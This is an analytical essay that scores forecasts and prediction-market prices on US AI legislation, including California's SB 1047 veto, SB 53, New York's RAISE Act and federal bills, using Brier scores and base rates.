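Odds are missing for the period just after the bill's introduction, but later figures provide a rough benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking California's Proposed AI Legislation* followed 30 AI bills in 2024, and 20 passed both houses. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of all bills that reached him that year, according to CalMatters (2025). Multiplying the two-thirds passage rate by the 84% of bills he did not veto gives an AI bill about a 56% chance of becoming law. Forecasters could not have calculated this in February, because both figures come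 from the end of the session, but by this benchmark, giving the bill an even chance at the start would not have been unusually optimistic.

The 32–1 Senate vote in May was good news for the bill but revealed little about whether Newsom would sign it. When a reporter asked him about the bill that month, he equivocated and talked about balancing calls for regulation against overdoing it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. He could have given that answer whether he planned to sign the bill or veto it.

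By late summer traders put the chance of a veto at about 50%. On Polymarket, the bill's chance of becoming law was still 46% just before Newsom discussed it in public on 17 September. The market was busy for one on AI policy, with 519 traders making 3,360 transactions worth $554,000 in total, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades. The average transaction was about $165, so a single small bet could not have moved the price far, whereas one could on Manifold's 2025 market on a California safety bill.

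Prices can still differ from what traders believe. One of the largest holders of "no" shares on Manifold put the chance of a veto at about 60% and described the position as largely an emotional hedge, meaning a bet that pays out if the result you want doesn't happen. If many of the bill's supporters did this, they would have pushed the price of "yes" below their own estimates. Since the bill failed, the hedging would have made the market look more accurate, but not because traders had any insight into Newsom.

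### Was a 15% veto rate the right starting point?

In an online discussion late that summer, one commentator asked why people gave a veto a 50% chance when Newsom usually vetoed only about 15% of bills. It was a good question, because forecasters often go wrong by focusing on the details of a case and forgetting how similar cases usually turn out.

The 15% figure was slightly too low even for an ordinary bill that reached Newsom at the end of the session, as SB 1047 did. He vetoed about 18% of the nearly 1,000 bills passed in the final days of the 2024 session, compared with nearly 16% of about 1,200 bills overall. That implies about ten vetoes among the 200 earlier bills, or roughly 5%, though rounding makes this imprecise. Late bills were therefore more likely to be vetoed, but not by nearly enough to justify 50%.

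The replies gave political reasons for a higher chance of a veto. Newsom was widely thought to want the presidency, so he needed technology donors and national Democratic leaders more than state legislators did. He would also be personally responsible for signing or vetoing the bill, whereas few people notice how one Assembly member votes. One participant put the chance of a veto at 80%, reasoning that Newsom would not want to anger big technology companies or Pelosi and had little to gain by signing. The same person gave little weight to the usual veto rate because the bill was unusually controversial, citing Pelosi's denunciation as an example. Another pointed to seven Democratic "no" votes and many abstentions, and guessed that few bills on Newsom's desk had more opposition from his own party, but admitted to not having checked.

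Newsom could veto 18% of all bills and still veto a much higher share of bills like SB 1047. Suppose he receives 1,000 bills and vetoes 180, including 10 of the 20 that face organised opposition from a major industry and from leaders of his own party. The right forecast for a bill in that group of 20 would be 50%. A forecast of 80% would be right only if he vetoed 16 of them.

Nobody in the discussion had counted the bills in the small group, but the pattern was well known. CalMatters writes in its 2025 guide to Newsom's decisions that he vetoes some bills because they are controversial or because powerful special interests oppose them. In September 2024, CalMatters (2024) reported that observers thought the fate of the AI bills might depend heavily on industry pressure, especially claims that the state was making itself uncompetitive.

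OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* also names Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against the bill. The account relies on anonymous sources on the losing side, so its claims about who persuaded Newsom deserve some caution, but anyone could have known about the donation before the veto.

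Other evidence suggested that Newsom would sign. A poll found 62% of Californians in favour of the bill and 25% against, using wording that a supporter group and a prominent critic had agreed on. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, said the state should probably pass the bill. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the benefits likely exceeded the costs but did not endorse the bill, as Zvi recounts in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. Participants in the discussion also wondered whether Newsom would want to look soft on big technology companies.

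The poll was probably the weakest of these signals. Most voters had given little thought to the bill, so Newsom could expect few of them to punish him for a veto, while the companies and donors who opposed it would hold it against him if he signed. Musk's support was surprising, given his usual hostility to regulation, but a Democratic governor had little need to please him.

Given what people knew in early September, a forecast of around 50% looks much more defensible than 15%. The veto partly supports this. It was 5.3 times as likely if the true probability was 80% than if it was 15%, but only 1.6 times as likely under 80% as under 50%. One veto is therefore fairly good evidence against using the general rate for this bill, but it can't show whether the cautious or the confident traders had better judgment.

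### What moved the price on 17 September

On 17 September Newsom told an audience that he had not decided whether to sign the bill, according to *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), a briefing published the next day. He also warned that the bill could have a "chilling effect". Polymarket's price for the bill becoming law fell that day from 46% to 20%, Zvi later reported.

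Traders evidently paid more attention to the warning than to the claim that he was undecided. The odds implied by the price fell from 0.85 to 1 in favour of the bill to 0.25 to 1. That change makes sense if a governor planning a veto is about 3.4 times as likely to make such remarks as one planning to sign. This seems reasonable, because a governor about to sign a bill has little reason to give its opponents a new argument, while one about to veto it may want to prepare people for the news.

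A copy of Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* saved on 20 September shows similar odds: 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for the bill becoming law without his signature. Odds on saved pages can be days old, but these are so close to Polymarket's new level that they probably date from after the remarks.

The same page lists other Manifold markets on the bill, with slightly different prices.

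| Manifold market | Price shown | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| Which action will Newsom take? | 17% signature, 6% unsigned | 23% |
| Will the bill become law this session? | 26% | 26% |
| Will Newsom veto it? | 75% | 25% |
| Market tied to the Metaculus question | 23% | 23% |

The 23% in the last row is the price set by Manifold's traders, not Metaculus' own crowd forecast. It was arguably too high. The criteria quoted in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047* required the governor to sign the bill, so on a strict reading, the bill becoming law without his signature would have counted as "no". A trader who believed the 17% for a signature should have priced this market at 17% too. Either traders expected a looser ruling or they hadn't read the criteria carefully.

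Traders may also have overpriced the chance that the bill would become law without Newsom's signature. They put it at 6%, and long shots tend to stay a few points too high. CalMatters notes that governors rarely let bills become law this way. Doing so would have been especially odd for a bill that both sides were watching, since Newsom would have angered its opponents without getting credit from its supporters.

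After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, said that the result had been obvious to anyone paying attention after the "chilling effect" comments. He blamed the markets' uncertainty on poor judgment and perhaps too little trading. In *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson wrote that he was not greatly surprised either, because Newsom had given clear indications beforehand.

Zvi replied that if the veto was so obvious, people had passed up free money. Prices at the time support his point. With "yes" at 20%, a "no" share cost about 80 cents and paid a dollar within two weeks if the governor vetoed the bill. That 25% return was much more attractive than a 4-cent gain that takes a year to arrive. Traders who were sure of a veto had good reason to keep buying "no" until the price of "yes" was close to zero. They didn't, which suggests that few people were both sure and willing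 to bet, whatever they later remembered thinking.

Polymarket kept its market open after the veto in case the legislature overrode it. One of the last trades was a purchase of 500 "no" shares at 99.9 cents each, for which the buyer put up about $500 to make 50 cents.

Share prices aren't a useful second measure of the odds. Zvi found no substantial movement in technology stocks on 17 September or on 30 September, the first day of trading after the veto, and concluded that investors didn't expect the bill to affect the AI industry much. But the lack of movement rules out only a large expected effect. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 2%, then a 26-percentage-point drop in the bill's chance of becoming law should have raised the share price by about 0.5%, which is too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

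If Newsom meant what he wrote in his veto letter, the forecasters who predicted the veto were right for the wrong reasons. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. Forecasters had expected a veto because of donors, industry and his ambitions, and no one in the online discussion had suggested that he might find the bill too narrow. Zvi and other supporters of the bill thought the explanation was insincere, and they may be right, since Newsom had worried in public about the bill's effect on smaller developers only weeks earlier.

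### How the score depends on the date

The bill did not become law, so the outcome is 0 and a forecast's signed error is simply the probability it gave.

| Forecast | When | Chance of becoming law | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from 2024 passage and veto rates | Introduction, calculated later | 56% | 0.31 | +0.56 |
| Newsom's usual veto rate and nothing else | After final passage | 85% | 0.72 | +0.85 |
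| Traders' rough estimate | Late summer | 50% | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Polymarket, before Newsom's remarks | 17 September | 46% | 0.21 | +0.46 |
| Polymarket, after them | 17 September | 20% | 0.04 | +0.20 |
| Manifold's main market | Saved 20 September | 26% | 0.07 | +0.26 |
| Polymarket's last trades | After the veto | 0.1% | 0.00 | +0.00 |

Polymarket's Brier score improved by about four-fifths in one day, 17 September. The forecast would rate as barely better than a coin flip if scored that morning, but as good if scored that evening. Both times were about twelve days before the veto, so even a rule such as "score every forecast two weeks before the outcome" could produce either rating, depending on how the days are counted.

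Averaging over the month Newsom had the bill is fairer. If the price had held at 46% for the 19 days from final passage to his remarks, and at 20% for the 12 days after that, the average Brier score would be 0.15 and the average signed error +0.36. Real prices varied more than this, but these averages would have to change a lot for the forecast to look excellent or terrible.

An AI company deciding in early September whether to start work on a safety protocol had only the earlier, less accurate price to go by.

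When a bill fails, every forecast above zero has a positive signed error, even an excellent one, so the positive errors in the table do not show that forecasters generally expect too much regulation. The other AI bills on Newsom's desk are a better test of whether people overestimated his willingness to sign.

### The AI bills Newsom signed

Newsom signed almost every other AI bill that reached him. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) counts 18 new laws and Linklaters' *A delicate balance* counts 17, probably because they use different definitions of an AI bill.

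Most of these laws are much narrower than SB 1047. Several deal with deepfakes in pornography and political advertising, and others protect performers from digital copies of their voice or appearance. AB 3030 makes healthcare providers tell patients when AI has written a message about their care. AB 2013 is broader and requires developers, from 2026, to publish information about their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. MultiState reported within weeks that a federal judge had blocked one of the laws on political deepfakes.

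SB 942 is the only one of these laws with a market probability that can be compared with SB 1047's. It requires AI companies to supply free tools that help people recognise AI-generated content. Manifold's page from 20 September shows a 61% chance of the bill becoming law, which gives a Brier score of 0.15 and a signed error of −0.39. Newsom had signed it on 19 September, so either the figure was already out of date or nobody had traded on the news.

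Even before the governor signed SB 942, the market's 61% chance that he would do so was low. The bill had passed the legislature and had attracted much less attention than SB 1047, so the general veto rate was a sensible guide, and it implied about an 82% chance that he would sign. Perhaps traders assumed that a governor who doubted one AI bill would doubt them all. The market may also have been too small for anyone to bother correcting the price.

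| | SB 1047 | SB 942 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed | |
| Manifold price, page of 20 September | 26% | 61% | |
| Brier score of that price | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Signed error of that price | +0.26 | −0.39 | −0.07 |
| Brier score of an 82% forecast | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Signed error of an 82% forecast | +0.82 | −0.18 | +0.32 |

The probabilities Manifold's traders gave these two bills of becoming law add up to 0.87, and one became law, so the traders slightly underestimated government action. Two bills are too few to establish a tendency, but they show that judging California forecasts on SB 1047 alone would be misleading.

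The veto rate looks much more accurate as a forecast across the whole group of bills than for SB 1047 alone. On 3 September, Tech Policy Press listed 19 AI bills awaiting Newsom's decision, including SB 1047. Its list doesn't exactly match the ones behind the later counts, but suppose he signed 17 of the 19. A forecaster who gave every bill an 82% chance of being signed would have expected 15.6 laws, slightly too few. Their average Brier score would be a very good 0.10, even though SB 1047 alone accounted for more than a third of their total error. The commentator's starting veto rate of 15% was sound for California's AI bills as a group, but it failed most conspicuously on SB 1047.

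Few people want to bet on a bill that the governor will almost certainly sign, such as one about AI literacy in schools, so the record contains a well-traded market on the SB 1047 veto and hardly any on the AI bills that became law. A tally of popular questions will therefore make governments look less active than they were. A tally of laws will make them look more active than they were, because it gives the AI literacy bill the same weight as a bill that would have put safety duties on the world's largest AI developers.

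The market on SB 1047 resolved "no," but California kept trying to regulate frontier models after the veto. In his veto letter, Newsom rejected the idea that the state should wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he promised to work on new legislation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he then convened experts to draft a policy framework for frontier models. A year to the day after the veto, he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. Forecasters who gave SB 1047 a good chance of becoming law were wrong about that bill, but they would have been right if they had predicted that California would enact some law on frontier models by the end of 2025.

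## State frontier-model laws in 2025: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 covers much the same companies as SB 1047 but relies on transparency instead of audits, shutdown duties and a ban on risky releases. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, these duties codify recommendations that Newsom's expert group made in June 2025.

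Legislators weakened the bill again shortly before the final votes. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they removed a requirement for outside audits from 2030 and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Senate accepted the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan, and Newsom had until 13 October to decide.

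New York's legislature had passed its own frontier-model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June. That version was closer to SB 1047. According to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an essay from December 2025, it barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, gave them 72 hours to report safety incidents and set fines of up to $30 million. The bill defined large developers by their spending on computing, so it could have covered a well-funded company with no revenue.

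Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass "chapter amendments", a second bill that alters the first. Hochul signed the extensive amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects. The amendments replaced the computing test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

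### SB 53: thirteen traders and one expert

Manifold's thinly traded market on whether California would pass an AI safety bill in 2025 stood at 51% in January, 47% in June and 52% in September. The market resolved "yes", so these prices have Brier scores between 0.23 and 0.28, close to the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

Only 13 people had traded in the market by September, three more than in January, so the 52% is roughly the opinion of whoever traded last. Traders also didn't have much reason to study the bill, since the most successful one made 417 mana (play money) over the market's life, less than half of a new user's free allowance. By comparison, 519 people traded real money on SB 1047.

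The September price dates from 16 August at the latest, because a page saved that day for another Manifold market already lists it. The legislature didn't pass the bill until four weeks later, so we can't read the price as a forecast of what Newsom would do with SB 53 on his desk. There seems to have been no larger market on the bill, and no Metaculus, Polymarket or Kalshi question about it.

The best surviving forecast came from Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later worked as a White House AI adviser. In early September he told Transformer, "with roughly 75% confidence", that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on 29 September, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.06 and a signed error of −0.25.

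Ball was probably more confident of a signature than 75% suggests, because the Assembly hadn't voted yet and Newsom could have waited until October. If Ball put the chance of passage at 95% and the chance that any signature would come in September at 90%, his forecast implies an 88% chance that Newsom would sign the bill if it reached him (0.75 ÷ 0.95 ÷ 0.90). That is close to Newsom's usual rate. He signed 86% of the bills he received from 2019 to 2024, or 4,916 of 5,724 (Micheli 2025, *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*).

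The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also thought SB 53 more likely to be signed than its predecessor, SB 1047. It pointed out that the bill contained only transparency requirements, relied on the governor's own working group, and had Anthropic's endorsement. These were good reasons, but the forecast could have meant anything from slightly better odds than SB 1047's to near certainty.

Transformer was less sure, noting that Newsom needed money from the technology industry and that Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047, might persuade him that the new bill was too similar. On 18 September, Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) still described the governor as facing a dilemma. But much of the opposition had become quieter, and the bill was based on advice Newsom himself had asked for. A probability of about 80% that he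 would sign looks reasonable for mid-September, well above the price on Manifold.

### RAISE: from 24% to a signature

Traders were much more pessimistic about New York at first. Manifold's *Will there be a NY State AI Safety bill in 2025?* was at 25% in January and 24% on 8 June. It had risen to 63% by 16 August, with 18 traders, and was still there in September. For a "yes", the governor had to sign a bill on AI safety or AI regulation, "such as the RAISE Act", during 2025. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, which makes the answer "yes".

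The criteria, read literally, didn't require a frontier-model law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also enacted rules for chatbots and for disclosing synthetic media that year. A trader who expected the creator to count such laws should have estimated a probability far above 25%.

The rise from 24% to 63% gives a rough estimate of how likely traders had thought the legislature was to pass a bill. If they would always have given a passed bill a 63% chance of being signed, their 24% in early June implies that they gave a bill only a 38% chance of passing (0.24 ÷ 0.63). Later that month RAISE passed the Assembly 119 to 22 and the Senate 58 to 1. One trader cited these votes to argue that the odds of a signature were better than even and "definitely above 36", which suggests that the price was still 36% after both chambers had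 voted.

Larger markets on RAISE existed, but only in play money. The biggest was Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, which had 37 traders and a volume of 140,000 mana by the time it resolved. Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* had 30 traders and a volume of 52,000 mana. The December essay's search of the exchanges Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt found nothing on the bill.

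The biggest market gave the RAISE Act a 63% chance on 2 August and 62% on 13 October. Newsom signed SB 53 between those dates. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had predicted that his signature would give Hochul political cover to sign RAISE. If traders agreed, the price should have risen. But total volume was about 31,000 mana on both dates, so hardly anyone had traded on the news.

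Some traders also misjudged when the governor would act. In New York, the legislature normally sends a bill to the governor only when she asks for it, and governors tend to leave controversial bills until the end of the year. In the second market, one trader sold because the year was nearly over and there had been no news. Another replied that Hochul was expected to decide around Christmas, and bought 2,000 mana of "yes". Since the decision was expected in December, the lack of news before then was no reason to lower the price.

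Both markets had reached 80% by 8 December, the day before Hochul received the bill. A week later, the larger had fallen to 43% and the other to 49%. She signed it on 19 December, so both prices were further from the outcome in the last week than in the summer.

Part of the fall came from a dispute about whether an amended bill would still count as the RAISE Act. On 11 December, the creator of the larger market ruled that the market would resolve as "not approved by the legislature" if the text of SB 53 replaced the bill almost word for word. Traders then had to estimate both whether Hochul would sign and how much of the original bill would survive. The creator, who was also trading, sold 9,710 mana of "yes" shares at about that time.

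The ruling can't fully explain the drop, because the second market depended only on whether Hochul signed the bill by 31 December, and it fell almost as far. Either its traders assumed that this market would also exclude a rewritten bill, or they had begun to expect a veto. President Trump's order against state AI laws, issued a week before Hochul signed, may have added to their doubts.

The larger market, whose last price for "has become law" was 90%, was still unresolved after the bill was signed. Its creator sold a large "no" position to avoid having a stake in the ruling, waited for the amended text and asked two AI models, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, whether it was still the same bill. Both answers were yes, and the creator resolved the market to "has become law" on 9 January. A stricter judge could have ruled that it was a different bill, given the "overwhelming convergence"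 between the two states' laws that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) later described. That ruling would have given the 43% price a Brier score of 0.18 instead of 0.32.

Good Judgment Open avoided the problem by asking whether RAISE would become law before 7 February 2026, regardless of how much the text had changed. Its question, *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), opened on 28 November. An undated copy from while the question was open shows the crowd at 59%, up from 31% a day earlier. A change that large in one day usually means that the crowd is very small or is reacting to major news, and the copy doesn't show which. The Brier score is 0.47 for the 31% forecast and 0.17 for the 59% forecast.

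| Forecast | Date of forecast or saved page | Probability | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 (Manifold) | January 2025 | 51% | 0.24 | −0.49 |
| The same | June 2025 | 47% | 0.28 | −0.53 |
| The same | August and September 2025 | 52% | 0.23 | −0.48 |
| SB 53 becomes law by the end of September (Ball) | Early September 2025 | 75% | 0.06 | −0.25 |
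| New York enacts an AI safety bill in 2025 (Manifold) | January 2025 | 25% | 0.56 | −0.75 |
| The same | June 2025 | 24% | 0.58 | −0.76 |
| The same | August and September 2025 | 63% | 0.14 | −0.37 |
| RAISE becomes law by 1 January 2026 (Manifold) | 13 October 2025 | 62% | 0.14 | −0.38 |
| The same | 8 December 2025 | 80% | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| The same | 16 December 2025 | 43% | 0.32 | −0.57 |
| Hochul signs RAISE by 31 December (Manifold) | 30 October 2025 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.40 |
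| The same | 15 December 2025 | 49% | 0.26 | −0.51 |
| RAISE becomes law before 7 February 2026 (Good Judgment Open) | Between 28 November and 19 December 2025 | 59% | 0.17 | −0.41 |

### Did forecasters learn too much from the 2024 veto?

Every signed error in the table is negative, but this is weak evidence that the veto of SB 1047 made forecasters too pessimistic. Once both states had acted, almost any forecast would have produced a negative error, and all 13 rows concern just two laws.

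A rough calculation from the June prices, when both outcomes were still far off, shows how weak the evidence is. If the prices of 47% for California and 24% for New York were correct and the two decisions were independent, both states would have passed a law 11% of the time. If the decisions were closely linked, the figure could be as high as 24%. If the true chances were 60% and 50%, and the decisions were independent, both states would have passed a law 30% of the time. Under independence, the outcomes therefore favour the higher numbers by less than three to one.

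To blame the low forecasts on the veto, we would also need to know what the same people would have forecast without it. A market on whether any state would pass a frontier-model law by the end of 2025, open both before and after the veto, could have shown this, but none seems to exist. January's 51% forecast for California was only slightly below the 56% that the 2024 passage and veto rates implied for a typical AI bill at its introduction. In New York, the worst forecasts came before the legislature voted. The California governor's veto was a poor reason to doubt New York's legislators, and there is no evidence that traders considered it.

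MultiState's forecast is the clearest written example of someone drawing the wrong lesson from the veto. It predicted that legislators in 2025 would focus on broad consumer protection bills like the one Colorado had enacted in 2024. It was right about the number of bills, later counting 33 of that kind in 2025 and only a dozen on AI safety. But the consumer protection bills made little progress, Colorado postponed its own law, and what MultiState called the previous year's "biggest AI regulatory defeat" was revived. The forecast was one firm's view and had no probability attached.

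A forecaster who concluded from the SB 1047 veto that Newsom tends to veto AI bills that business fights hard would have done quite well in 2025. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) lists 23 technology bills, of which he vetoed 5, or 22%, compared with 13.4% of all the bills he received that year. The comparison is rough because Mithani chose the most notable bills. The vetoed bills included one limiting children's access to companion chatbots, which technology lobbyists had campaigned against, and one requiring employers to tell workers about automated decisions, which chambers of commerce opposed.

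Putting SB 53 in that group would have been a mistake, because Wiener had spent the year removing what had made its predecessor hard to sign. Hochul got similar concessions before she signed RAISE. Forecasters probably focused too much on whether the governor would accept a controversial bill as written, when legislators still had months to rewrite it.

Markets gave no separate odds on how strong the laws would be. In December, a company subject to RAISE could find an 80% chance that Hochul would sign, but no estimate of whether the ban on risky deployments or the $30 million fines would survive. The essay on the bill attempted to estimate the chance of major amendments but did not reach a figure. Its two sources differed even on how often Hochul amends bills at all, with one giving a rate of one in seven and the other one in three.

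## Bills in Congress: federal AI law and the moratorium on state laws

The US Congress passed no general law on AI between 2023 and 2025, and by 2025 hardly any forecasters expected one. It did pass a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Forecasting sites therefore had to decide whether the law on images counted as an AI law. The House vote is also hard to include in a count of how much governments regulated, because it was a vote to block regulation.

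### Hammond's bet and the Congress of 2023–24

Leaders of both chambers started 2023 intending to pass comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025). They convened experts and introduced several frameworks. The 224 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022) gave a final probability of 1% that a member would introduce a bill to limit the use of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, before 2024. The question resolved to "no". Any member can introduce a bill, and members introduced many about AI in 2023, so the answer probably depended on how strictly Metaculus interpreted "limiting the use".

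The policy writer Samuel Hammond made the most confident forecast of action. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), published that August, he announced a bet with Ezra Brodey that major AI regulation would become federal law by 10 January 2025. Hammond stood to win $400 or lose $800, so he could expect to profit only if the chance of such a law was above two-thirds. But he wrote in the same essay that the chance "may not be high in absolute terms", so he may have been willing to risk $800 to draw attention to his argument.

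He argued that Congress is usually slow but can act suddenly. It had passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared Covid a pandemic, and he expected some event within 12 to 18 months to push legislators to act on AI in the same way. He thought fear of deepfakes before the 2024 election would give them a deadline, and that Democrats would want to act before they lost the Senate. He acknowledged that Congress usually does nothing, that it had overdue defence and aviation bills to finish, and that election years leave little time for bipartisan work.

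The pandemic comparison is a fair reason to go above the base rate, but a forecast close to 67% requires implausibly strong assumptions. Even an 80% chance of a wake-up event in time and an 80% chance that Congress would respond to it with a law give only 64%.

Hammond had given himself generous terms. Manifold's *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill* had the same deadline as the bet, to the minute, and listed 20 kinds of provision in seven fields, from a right to have personal data erased to disclosure of the computing power used in training. A bill needed only one of them to count.

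Congress enacted none of the 20. Its last opportunity was the annual defence bill, which it passed on 18 December 2024 and which several senators had come to see as the bill most likely to carry AI legislation. The law firm Mintz described the bill's AI provisions in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). They included pilot programmes, training courses, a working group with allies and encouragement to use AI in audits, and Mintz concluded that they did not substantially regulate the use of AI. If we take 67% as Hammond's forecast, it has a Brier score of 0.44. Manifold's traders gave a probability of 8% on the same question in December 2024, but by then the session was almost over.

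### Licences and a new agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to take a licence away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). The next day Metaculus opened the question *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), with a deadline at the end of 2025. The question included California because most leading developers have their headquarters there.

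Saved copies of the licensing question's forecasts include only later figures, not the opening one, which would best show how seriously people took Altman's proposal that week. A November 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* lists the licensing question at 14%. An undated copy has it at 10%, with the middle half of forecasters between 5% and 15%. By autumn 2025 the Metaculus crowd's forecast was 0.1%. Neither government introduced a licence, so the answer was "no".

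Traders on Manifold's version of the question were less sceptical and much slower to change their minds. A copy of Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* shows that they put the chance at 24% in September 2024 and 22% the following January. On Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, which had 20 traders, the probability was still 21% in June 2025. If 24% was right in mid-September, with fifteen and a half months left, and the monthly chance stayed the same, the price should have fallen to about 11% by mid-June without any news.

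This long shot was probably overpriced because nobody was following a small play-money market on an idea that had dropped out of the news. The usual explanation is that correcting such a price earns too little, but a "no" share bought at 79% would have returned 27% in about half a year.

Altman's proposal also led to a Manifold market, *Will the U.S. create a new federal agency to regulate AI*, which stood at 13% in September 2024, with a deadline at the end of that year. The creator required an organisation with authority to regulate AI generally, which excluded advisory boards and offices that only help an existing agency use AI. One trader objected that the last new agency had been the Department of Homeland Security, created in a rare moment of national unity, and that the price was far above the base rate.

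The objection was sound. Even if Congress created a new regulator of some kind every five years, the chance of one appearing in the last three and a half months of 2024 would be about 6%, and the chance of one for AI would be lower. The market probability was 13% again in December, but it would have fallen to about 4% by then if the monthly chance had stayed constant. The Manifold market resolved to "no" on 2 January.

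### "Regulate AI development"

Manifold's traders were most optimistic about the market with the vaguest title, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* In September 2024 they gave a 45% chance of "yes". The rules required a law or executive order intended to make it illegal for leading companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. That is much stricter than the title suggests, since most people would count a reporting duty as regulation. The market resolved to "no".

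The election hardly affected the price, which was 43% in December 2024, after Republicans had won the White House and both chambers. Mintz wrote that month that the new majority was unlikely to push for substantial AI regulation and would favour deregulation and research spending. A trader who agreed should have sold. The market had only 35 traders over its life, so one or two sales would have moved the price.

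A December 2024 copy of Manifold's *Will any US state announce a similar version of the EU AI* lists five of the markets below. The licensing price comes from the January copy.

| Manifold market | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Legal restrictions on large training runs by 1 January 2025 | 5% | No |
| Major AI law by 10 January 2025 | 8% | No |
| New federal AI agency by the end of 2024 | 13% | No |
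| Legislation before 2026 that substantially slows US AI progress | 18% | No |
| US or California licences before 2026 | 22% | No |
| US regulates AI development by the end of 2025 | 43% | No |

The six prices add up to 1.09 expected events, but none happened, so the average signed error is +0.18. The average Brier score is an excellent 0.05. If the prices were right and the events were independent, there was a 28% chance that none would happen. The true figure is higher because the events overlap a good deal: a licensing law, for example, would probably have settled several markets at once. It can't exceed 57%, the chance that the most likely event would not happen. The traders leaned towards expecting action, but six related markets are not enough to show a habit.

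Executive orders could also have settled some of these markets, including Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*. Those markets therefore measure expectations of the federal government as a whole, and a forecaster who expected Congress to do nothing could still have bought "yes".

### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't count

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and, as IAPP explains, requires internet platforms to remove them. The law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected AI topics, listed it as the only enacted federal law in both January and August 2026.

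The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on whether Congress would "substantively" regulate AI before 2026 had the most careful wording, and it excluded the Act. To count, a law had to pass three tests:

1. It had to name artificial intelligence or a recognisable AI technology explicitly.
2. It had to create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards, prohibited uses, or compliance rules with someone to enforce them.
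3. It had to go beyond general technology regulation and target the capabilities, processes or risks of AI specifically.

Research funding, study committees, bare definitions and executive orders were not enough.

The Act passes the first test because its text mentions AI as one way of making such images. It arguably passes the second, since it has criminal penalties and a removal duty. It fails the third because it prohibits publishing images without consent, whether they are real or fake. Generating a fake image and showing it to nobody does not violate the Act, and developers of image generators have no new duties.

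That third test had a large effect on the score. The RAND crowd's forecast was about 4% on 1 May 2025, judging from a participant's saved copy of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which shows how far the crowd had moved since that person's last forecast. A 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.002. If the Act had counted, the score would have been 0.92, close to the worst possible, for the same judgment about Congress. Forecasters who had read the question's background notes knew they could ignore the bill.

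Another participant's RAND Forecasting Initiative page shows that the crowd forecast had dropped to 1% by 17 July, and it was at 1% when the question closed. Metaculus forecasters were a little less sure. A September 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) lists a related question, about a federal AI regulation bill before 2026, at 5%.

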